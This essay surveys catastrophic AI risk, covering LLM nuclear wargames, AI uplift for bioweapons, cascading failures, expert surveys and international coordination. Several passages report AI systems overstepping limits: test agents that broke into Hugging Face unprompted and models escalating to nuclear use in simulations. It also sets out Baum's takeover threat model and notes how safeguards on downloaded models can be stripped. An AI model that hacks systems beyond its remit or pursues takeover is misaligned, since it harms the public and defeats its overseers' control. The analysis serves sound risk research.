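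In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, the kind that could destroy the other country. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the 95 per cent as threats, but the paper gives the same figure for actual use.

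No player chose any of the eight concessions on offer. Only a quarter of the 268 nuclear moves were followed by the opponent backing down. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised actions. In those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and an expanded nuclear campaign. The opponent could not tell that the move was an accident. These two cases are more relevant to the danger of a cascade than the 95 per cent figure, because a small mistake can do far more harm once both sides are close to all-out war.

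In a much larger test, AI models rarely recommended using nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In half of the 151 scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and picked one of five options. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of the answers to these scenarios recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, but under 2 per cent recommended using them.

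The two results are closer than they look. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of independent decisions would use them at least once in

1 − 0.98³¹ = 47 per cent

of such games. The rest of the gap may come from the design, since Payne's players faced a live opponent and often a deadline, whereas Jensen's models answered one question at a time.

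Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 per cent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not others. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the countries' real policies. The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. For *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models read the same history of a worsening crisis and chose the final move. Jensen and colleagues report that some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

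### How far the games apply to real crises

The rules of a war game may encourage dramatic moves. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers. When the models set their own aims, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that side had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their models could write any move, while Payne's chose from a menu, so they can't tell which difference between the studies mattered. But real governments have aims, so a model with orders to win a dispute may be a better guide to how models would behave in military use than one with no orders.

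Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the models' training text is partly to blame. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie also object that games between models reveal nothing about how people would fight a war. That is a good reason not to use the games to predict wars, but a leader who takes advice from a model still needs to know how it behaves.

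People also escalate in wargames. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn American policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. However, when Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China, the models were significantly more aggressive.

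Simulations with more realistic scenarios have produced smaller wars. Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, describes simulations in which a model received military doctrine, historical cases and detailed situations, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use usually began when one side was about to lose the regional war, and it mostly stayed limited. By the famine estimates, a war that ended after the use of a few small nuclear weapons would fall far short of the 10 per cent threshold.

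Language models do not command nuclear weapons, but they already advise human strategists, Payne told Axios (Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026)). Rivera and colleagues worry that busy officials could approve a model's proposals with so little thought that the model would in effect be deciding. These experiments did not test that, because no human leader took part in them.

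The results are a strong argument against relying on a single answer from a model in a crisis, though they do not give a probability of war. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, goes further, arguing that no wargame involving language models should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Until such a case exists, Matlin would use these games to look for faults in AI advisers.

### Whether AI helps someone start an outbreak

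A deliberate release causes a pandemic only if someone starts an outbreak and it spreads out of control. Suppose AI doubles the yearly chance of a release from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and 1 in 10 releases causes a pandemic. A better public health response that reduced the share of releases causing pandemics to 1 in 20 would cancel the increase in pandemic risk.

Making a biological weapon has been difficult even for well-funded groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts in the 1990s failed. The worry is that AI could supply the knowledge such groups lack. In a test by Götting and colleagues (2025), expert virologists correctly answered an average of 22 per cent of practical questions from their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent on the full test.

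AI also helps beginners with biology tasks done on paper or a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people from fields such as English and philosophy on written questions, and 47 people with scientific and programming experience on longer computing tasks. Those with access to AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

The effect in a real laboratory was much smaller. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to complete tasks that together resembled making a virus. The participants worked with a harmless virus and received no instruction in how to do the tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI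 (5.2 per cent) completed the central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

People with AI did get further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong technical details, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Nine successes are too few to rule out that AI cut the success rate by three-quarters or raised it to 2.6 times what it would have been. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

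The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because answering a question takes knowledge, whereas laboratory work also takes practice and equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply. Trained biologists already have the practical skills, so they might gain more from the same advice. Specialists have already used AI to design new, working viruses that infect only bacteria (King and colleagues, 2025). Hong's trial is weak evidence about what a beginner could do now, because its participants used models from mid-2025 and today's are considerably more capable.

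### How laboratories try to prevent misuse

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. The protections include filters that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous answers. OpenAI added similar measures to its ChatGPT agent two months later. Some developers of specialised biological models also exclude training data on viruses that infect people.

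Participants in Hong's trial used models without the filters, so it measured how much AI helps without safeguards. In the computer-based study, most participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information even with safeguards in place. Filters also protect only the developer's own service, because someone who downloads a model can remove its restrictions. Companies that make DNA to order can still refuse a suspicious order, whichever model the customer used, but a buyer may be able to find a company that doesn't screen orders.

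### Spread and the public response

Once an outbreak has begun, its growth depends on the pathogen and on what people do about it. Suppose each infected person would infect three others if nobody took precautions. If 75 per cent of people have a vaccine that fully protects them, the branching ratio is

R = 3 × 0.25 = 0.75,

and the outbreak dies away. If false stories written by AI reduce the share to 60 per cent, R is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and the outbreak grows. The research on persuasion that Bales reviewed makes such an influence plausible, but does not establish that AI has reduced vaccination on anything like this scale.

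AI could also improve the response to a pandemic. If new cases double every week and AI helps researchers finish a vaccine four weeks earlier, they finish it when there are a sixteenth as many new cases.

Very few diseases could reach the 10 per cent threshold. To reach it, a disease that infected 60 per cent of humanity would have to kill about 17 per cent of those infected, whereas COVID-19 killed roughly 1 per cent or less. A disease that deadly would also frighten people into staying at home, which would slow its spread but might leave hospitals and food suppliers short of staff.

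### Whether the disaster would be "from" generative AI

In most of these scenarios, AI is only a small part of the cause. A nuclear war that began with a false AI warning would also need thousands of missiles and leaders willing to launch them. Asking whether a disaster would have happened without AI is not enough to determine how much of it to attribute to AI. That test would attribute all of the war to the warning and all of it to the missiles, because the war needed both, so the shares would add up to 200 per cent.

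Estimating how much AI raises the probability is more useful. Let p₀ be the chance of a disaster without AI and p₁ the chance with it. If AI never prevents a disaster that would otherwise have happened, the share of disasters in which it makes the difference is

(p₁ − p₀)/p₁.

Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes a laboratory success 1.4 times as likely. If so, AI would account for about 29 per cent of successes, though given the uncertainty in the estimate, the share could be anywhere from zero to 62 per cent.

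A narrow reading of "from generative AI" would count only disasters that AI itself starts or carries out. This keeps the category meaningful. Governments and armies use AI so widely that almost any future war will involve a model's summary at some point, and calling every such war an AI catastrophe would explain very little. It could also draw attention away from older dangers, such as large nuclear arsenals. Smaller arsenals would limit the deaths from a false warning whether it came from a language model, a satellite or a training exercise.

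A broad reading would include any disaster that AI made much more likely or much larger. Accident investigators likewise usually name several causes, as they did after the North American blackout of 2003. The narrow reading would exclude a nuclear strike that a leader ordered because of a model's bad advice, since a person gave the order. It would also give companies and armies an incentive to keep someone nominally in charge so that any disaster would count as human error.

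The broad reading is the better guide to precautions, as long as anyone using it says how much AI changes the odds. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people is 1 per cent a year without AI and 1.1 per cent with it. AI would account for only one such war in 11, so presenting the whole danger as an AI risk would be misleading. But the extra 0.1 percentage points would still mean an average of 5 million deaths a year, enough to justify very expensive precautions.

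## Whether a cascade would grow into a global catastrophe

A war or a pandemic kills people directly. A failure in software, finance or electricity kills mostly by cutting people off from something else, so it has much further to go before it could kill a tenth of humanity. It would have to meet five conditions:

1. The failure starts.
2. It leaves the sector where it began, as when a software fault stops deliveries of fuel.
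3. It spreads to other countries and regions.
4. It outlasts backups, stocks and attempts at repair.
5. It deprives people of something they cannot live without, such as food, clean water or medical care.

Most large disruptions so far have ended before becoming global catastrophes. In May 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. The shortage affected only part of the United States, and the pipeline restarted five days after the shutdown. The blackout of 28 April 2025 stopped trains and telephones across Spain and Portugal within minutes, but operators had restored almost all the power by the next morning.

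The fourth condition matters so much because most shortages become deadly only after some time. The world's grain stocks equal about 30 per cent of a year's consumption, though some countries hold far more than others. Clean water and hospital care would run short much sooner.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a disaster can meet some of the conditions at the same time or start at a later one. For example, a nuclear war that began with a false warning would go almost straight to the fifth condition.

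### Multiplying the chances

The middle column shows an invented probability that each condition will be met in the next decade, given that the earlier ones have been met.

| Condition | Chance in ordinary times | Chance with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | 50% | 50% |
| Leaves its sector | 20% | 60% |
| Crosses regions | 20% | 60% |
| Outlasts backups | 10% | 30% |
| Destroys something essential | 5% | 15% |
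| **All five** | **0.01%** | **0.81%** |

In the last column, one underlying cause makes each of the last four steps three times as likely, so the total is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as high. The cause might be a war in which attackers hit several utilities at once while governments have no crews or money to spare.

Nobody knows in advance whether such a cause will be present. If it is present one time in ten, the overall chance is

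0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.81% = 0.09%,

and nine-tenths of that comes from the one case in ten. An analyst who averaged each step separately would put the last four at 24, 24, 12 and 6 per cent. Multiplying those averages gives only 0.02 per cent, less than a quarter of the true figure.

Two people can therefore agree about how often each step happens and still disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, if only one of them thinks the steps are independent. There is good reason to doubt that they are, since a long power cut also disables telephones, fuel pumps and the crews who would repair the grid. Sienicki and Sienicki note that prevention and recovery may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. A government too disorganised to contain a failure in the first week may also be too disorganised to distribute food weeks later.

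But a connection between steps can also lower the risk. A failure that has spread to several countries is hard to ignore, so it may bring in money, engineers and emergency powers that a local failure would not. If that response halved the chances of each of the last two steps in the middle column, the overall probability would fall to 0.0025 per cent.

Sienicki and Sienicki's failure-mode analysis, published in October 2026, uses a longer chain that continues from a catastrophe to extinction or another permanent loss. They deliberately give no probabilities. They mainly call for separate evidence for each step, because proof that a failure can start doesn't show whether people could stop it. By that standard, an experiment in which an error spreads through six AI agents is evidence for an early step but not for the later ones. Blocking one essential step would stop a given chain, but another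 chain might bypass that step.

### The survey of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries for numerical estimates. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran three rounds of questions between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

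If governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, the average chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figures were 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21 per cent for cyberattacks and weapons. Both fell to about 12 per cent assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, and none of the 24 fell below 5 per cent.

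The survey behind these alarming figures set a low threshold for catastrophe. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, so an AI-related loss of that size would count even if nobody died. The usual threshold for a global catastrophe is 800 million deaths, 800 times the survey's. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened its report on the survey with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", but that figure also includes purely financial disasters.

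The 95 per cent interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, shows the uncertainty in the group's average, not the range of individual opinion. Experts disagreed most about how probable the worst outcomes were. They rated only the subjects they said they knew, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, and people who study a danger may be unusually worried about it. Of the 826 experts whom the researchers or other participants invited directly, 163 completed the survey.

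Nor can anyone add the 24 answers together. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85 per cent.

If every other catastrophe happened only alongside one from dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5 per cent. Links between separate risks lower the chance that at least one happens, but a single chain can become more likely to run to completion when its steps are linked. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure, and they warn readers not to infer one.

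Forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths produced far lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. The different definition must explain much of the gap. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records. But forecasters who have done well on elections and wars may not do as well on a new technology, and one of the tournaments took place in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

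Baum raises the more basic concern that some questions have no experts. An engineer may know how a model works but be no better than anyone else at estimating the chance that it will help cause a global disaster. The survey is therefore better evidence of what worries specialists than of how likely those things are to happen. It also did not distinguish between harm from one event and harm that spreads through a chain of failures, so its percentages cannot be used as the odds of a cascade.

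### Baum's takeover analysis, two years on

Baum's 2024 risk analysis compared language models' capabilities with those they might need to take over the world, and did not use surveys. It concerns AI systems seizing control rather than a chain of accidental failures, but in one of its scenarios people first automate so much of the economy that they cannot safely turn the systems off.

The analysis lists six abilities: improving their own intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. A seventh characteristic is having goals that would lead to a catastrophic takeover. Baum expresses the risk as

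R = P(able to take over) × P(catastrophic takeover, if able).

The models available in 2024 fell well short, most of all in planning. Baum cites a test in which GPT-4 struggled to write a sentence that still makes sense when its word order is reversed.

That comparison is now mostly out of date. In 2024, Baum wrote that models helped human hackers but seemed unable to carry out attacks alone. Two years later, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, which took both hacking and planning over many steps. Baum had recommended watching for this kind of change and preparing stricter rules in case it came. The break-in does not show that models can take over, since the agents had a narrow aim and left obvious traces, but the 2024 finding is no longer a reason for reassurance about 2026 models.

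### Why most failures stop

Failures often stop spreading because they reach systems that don't have the same weakness. If half of the systems a fault reaches run different software, its branching ratio is halved, which may be enough to end the chain. The CrowdStrike failure, for instance, crashed only computers that ran the company's program. People also find ways to work without the broken part, as Maersk's staff did after NotPetya.

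In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader sceptical case. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change a great deal, but over decades, because organisations have to redesign their work before they can rely on a new tool. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electric power because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers.

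Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does little to help identify patients whom doctors have not yet diagnosed. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

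If they are right, people will find many faults before many essential services depend on the faulty system, which makes the second step of the chain less likely. For example, an AI that took instructions too literally would fail at small jobs before anyone trusted it with large ones. Engineers can also limit the damage by making systems default to a safe state, giving them access only to what they need, and making their actions reversible.

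The evidence on how quickly generative AI is being adopted is mixed. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used it, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old. Pendleton and colleagues think American infrastructure operators are now moving too fast. Adoption can be slower than the technology's progress and still too fast for the people responsible for safety.

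Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their argument could fail if control were concentrated, for example if one company's AI agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed data on a catastrophic scale. They also explicitly exclude military AI, so their case for gradual change doesn't cover accidental nuclear war, which could most easily skip the early steps. They think the slow social harms described by the accumulative theory of AI risk are serious but unlikely to end in an existential catastrophe.

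They are equally sceptical of probabilities. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. There is no record of similar events or precise model for AI catastrophe, so estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. This objection applies to the invented percentages in the table as much as to the experts' answers. Readers can use such numbers to find the assumption behind a disagreement, but not to decide which side is right.

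### How the sceptics have changed their view

Attackers do not have to wait for hospitals or utilities to adopt AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) questioned whether AI was a normal technology. Thompson accepted that its effects on jobs were slow but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They explained that their argument against sudden job losses relies on slow adoption, whereas the danger from deliberate misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more and on how well society can recover.

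They found the history of the early internet reassuring. Teenagers could once bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, but safer software and faster repairs eventually restored the balance between attackers and defenders without restricting access to computers. They did not expect the adjustment to AI to be painless, however, and named schools, hospitals and power grids among the places at real risk.

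In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) had by September 2026 further conceded that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, partly because its abilities advance so unevenly. They still thought events had supported one of their main claims, that trouble would appear gradually. People noticed and publicised misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm.

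A visible small failure gives people time to prevent a larger one, but this helps only if they use the time. OpenAI, for example, let its test continue after an early alert. The known incidents are also only the ones somebody noticed, so they are not evidence that all misbehaviour is easy to see.

*AI is not normal technology*, an online response to the original essay, names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. It also argues that some of the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have failed or soon will. The essay had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at either.

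The sceptics have moved closer to those who worry about cascades, at least about what to do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but still expect human institutions to limit the pace of change. They describe resilience as the most neglected defence and want it to become central. Resilience measures such as working backups are worth having whether a catastrophe is likely or only possible.

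### What a record without catastrophe shows

Past recoveries relied on people and equipment that the failure had not affected, such as Ukraine's repair crews and Maersk's one surviving copy of its data. A larger failure would leave fewer people and less equipment available for recovery. Past recoveries will also become a poorer guide to future ones if companies dismiss the staff who made those recoveries possible.

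A few quiet years say very little about rare disasters in any case. If the chance of a catastrophe is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 per cent, there would be a 96 per cent chance of seeing none in the first four years after ChatGPT's release. It would take about 300 years without one to rule out a yearly chance that high with 95 per cent confidence.

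Sceptics can make a stronger argument by counting failures instead of years. If none of 300 serious outages has become a catastrophe, the chance that a given outage will become one is probably below 1 per cent. But if the true chance were 0.1 per cent and there were 30 such outages a year, the yearly risk would still be about 3 per cent. The argument also assumes that future outages will resemble past ones, and wider use of AI might make them different.

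A convincing argument that the risk is tiny can also be wrong. Baum gives this as a reason to study catastrophic risks even when experts agree they are minimal. Suppose an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01 per cent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is flawed and the real figure is 1 per cent. The overall chance is then about 0.06 per cent, mostly because the argument might be flawed. Arguments for a high risk can be flawed as well, and allowing for that lowers the estimate.

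Better records of ordinary failures would narrow the disagreement. For each large outage, investigators could note how many of the five steps it completed and what stopped it. The Colonial Pipeline shutdown completed the second step, and the blackout in Spain and Portugal completed part of the third. If failures started to outlast their backups more often, investigators would see it in these records before many people had died.

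## The argument that cross-border spread requires international coordination

A country with good backups can still lose its grain imports or have an outbreak of a new disease because of a failure elsewhere. Many scientists, officials and company leaders therefore want countries to coordinate on AI. Coordination can range from exchanging warnings to setting up a world regulator, and the case for exchanging warnings is much stronger.

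The full argument has five premises:

1. AI can cause harm that crosses borders.
2. No country can protect itself alone.
3. Everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer or state.
4. Competition punishes anyone who is careful alone.
5. An agreement could change what developers and states do, and others could check that they were keeping it.

The conclusion is that countries need an agreement on AI safety. If harm from AI crosses borders, countries have a reason to care about one another's AI, but that alone isn't a reason to sign a treaty. Spam email also crosses borders, and people deal with it mostly by filtering it when it arrives.

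### Who makes the argument

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature, and so are best addressed through international cooperation". That sentence does not explain why international risks are best addressed through cooperation. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, added a step to the argument in Venice in September 2024. They called AI safety a "global public good", which means every country benefits from it, including those that did nothing to provide it.

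Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines", or things that no AI system may do, with strong enforcement. This demand depends heavily on the premise that others could verify compliance.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) stresses cross-border harm and calls for a framework centred on the UN. It argues that one country's rules cannot constrain AI effectively, "yet no nation can remain unaffected". The report was published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, co-led the report and its November 2026 successor. Many of the contributors work for Chinese companies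 and institutes. The 2026 report calls for separate national efforts to become "closely connected joint action", but states that its findings do not represent any country's position.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

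Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relies more on the danger of competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- AI companies give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to that of employees. Anthropic has committed to this whatever its rivals do.
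- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

### Which harms cross borders

NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure show that software can spread harm around the world within hours, but it is less clear how often this happens. The 2025 World Internet Conference report cites 11,079 cyber incidents that the European Union's cybersecurity agency recorded in the year to June 2024. Only 322, about 3 per cent, were attacks that affected several member states. Attackers may have been abroad in many of the other cases, and the count does not show how many incidents involved AI. Still, much of the harm from AI stays within one country, and national law can deal with, for example, a hiring program that discriminates against local applicants.

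After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might be able to use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet. The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Such an attack would affect nearly every country at once, but a loss of that size is far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity.

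One country can sometimes prevent worldwide harm without an international agreement. CrowdStrike is an American company, so an American law requiring it to test each update on a few computers first could have protected its customers everywhere. When a danger comes from one company, that company's home government can act alone, and other countries only need to persuade it to do so. An agreement matters more when the disaster could start in any one of many countries.

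### How far a country can protect itself

Some of the best defences, such as the manual controls that Ukrainian crews used to restore power in 2015, do not require other countries' consent. These backups also work against storms, ordinary faults and attacks unrelated to AI. A government can build them without knowing whether a rival will keep its promises, so some critics think resilience at home is a better investment than diplomacy.

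These defences weaken when a shock lasts. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and kept deaths from COVID-19 very low for nearly two years, but it needed vaccines from abroad to reopen safely. A country that imports most of its food can store enough grain for some months, but a nuclear war might cause years of poor harvests. A poor country may also be unable to afford a second electricity control room or a stock of spare transformers.

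A rich country can shield itself from many software failures, so the claim that no country can protect itself is too strong. But it cannot shield itself from a severe pandemic or a worldwide famine. Resilience also helps neighbouring countries, because a port that keeps working during an attack does not cause shortages elsewhere.

### Weakest-link goods

The claim that everyone depends on the least careful country comes from the economics of public goods. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a round, low-lying island where each resident owns a slice of land and builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so a resident with a high wall gains nothing from it if a neighbour's wall is low. If sᵢ is the height of resident i's wall, everyone's protection is

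S = the smallest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ.

Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link good. With a best-shot good, by contrast, only the largest contribution counts.

Scott Barrett applied these ideas to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Eradicating smallpox, whose last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, was a weakest-link good because the virus could have spread again from any country where it survived. Deflecting an asteroid would be a best-shot good because one successful mission would save everybody.

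Some AI safety problems require every developer to be careful, because a single careless laboratory might release a dangerous model. Others might be solved by a single company, for example one that discovers a reliable way to detect deceptive models and publishes it for everyone. That kind of discovery requires research money and a willingness to share, and an agreement among all countries would add little.

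Now suppose that 20 countries each have an independent 1 per cent chance of starting a worldwide disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2 per cent.

If each of 20 countries has an independent 1 per cent chance of starting an AI catastrophe that spreads across borders, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2 per cent. If one country eliminates its own risk, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.99¹⁹ = 17.4 per cent. If all 20 halve their risk, it falls to 9.5 per cent.

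Suppose also that a disaster would cost each country $100 billion and that perfect safety costs a country $5 billion a year. A country that pays alone reduces its own expected loss by about $0.8 billion, so it has little reason to pay. If all 20 paid, each would avoid an expected loss of about $18 billion. All the countries would be better off with an agreement, although each would still be tempted to let the other 19 pay.

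By the same figures, halving the damage a country would suffer from a disaster would reduce its expected loss by about $9 billion a year, 11 times as much as it would gain by making its own AI perfectly safe. A selfish government would therefore spend on resilience first, for example by buying backups, and the risk of a disaster would stay at 18.2 per cent.

This example does not exactly match Hirshleifer's island, because every country adds to the risk, not only the worst one. The least careful country accounts for most of the risk only when it is much more dangerous than the rest. If one country had a yearly risk of 10 per cent and the other 19 had 0.1 per cent each, the total would be 11.7 per cent. Lowering the careless country's risk to 0.1 per cent would cut the total to 2 per cent, whereas perfect safety in all the others would leave it at 10 per cent.

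These probabilities can change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with set odds. For example, the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

### Whether a deal between two countries would be enough

Nearly all of the most advanced AI developers are in the United States and China. Suppose those two countries each had a 9 per cent yearly chance of starting a disaster and 18 other countries each had a 0.05 per cent chance. The yearly chance that at least one country would start a disaster would be 17.9 per cent. If the United States and China agreed to cut their risks to 1 per cent each, that chance would fall to 2.9 per cent, even if no other country joined the agreement.

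The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends starting with the United States and China. It wants the US government to use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of checking compliance. Countries with national AI institutes would work together on similar guidelines. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain could lead on global guardrails during its G20 presidency, but only if the United States and China take part.

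The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that Amodei's plan leaves countries out, arguing that risks "global in consequence require governance that is global in reach". But preventing a global disaster does not necessarily require every country's agreement. If an outbreak that would threaten everyone could start in only two laboratories, rules for those two laboratories could prevent it.

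The institute's better argument is that a system that excludes much of the world will lack legitimacy and make compliance harder to check. Excluded countries would bear part of the risk with no say in the rules, and a company that disliked the rules might move to one of those countries.

A deal between two countries would work best on dangers that arise while companies train and test their largest models. It would do less to prevent misuse, because the two governments could restrict what their companies publish but could not recall models people had already downloaded. The objection also weakens if more countries learn to build advanced models.

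### Whether competition punishes caution

Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) compares the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Every AI company might benefit if they all slowed down, but one that slowed alone could lose its customers. The same applies to the United States and China.

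A dispute in early 2026 gives some support to this view. Anthropic would not let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but Anthropic had lost business and the military still had a supplier. Anthropic had also recently dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind.

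Competition still leaves room for some caution. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline for a few weeks, and the United States did not lose its lead. A country that is six months ahead can spend a month on extra testing and still be ahead. Anthropic argues elsewhere that democracies have a substantial lead over China in computing power. The larger that lead, the less the United States needs an agreement before it slows down a little.

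Leaders' beliefs about the danger also affect whether they race. Suppose racing ahead is worth $200 billion to a country, including the losses it avoids by not falling behind, but raises the chance of a disaster that would cost it $10 trillion. If its leaders think racing adds 1 percentage point to that chance, the expected loss is $100 billion and they race. If they think it adds 3 points, the expected loss is $300 billion, so they have reason to slow down whatever their rival does. Better evidence about the danger could therefore make both sides more careful without a treaty.

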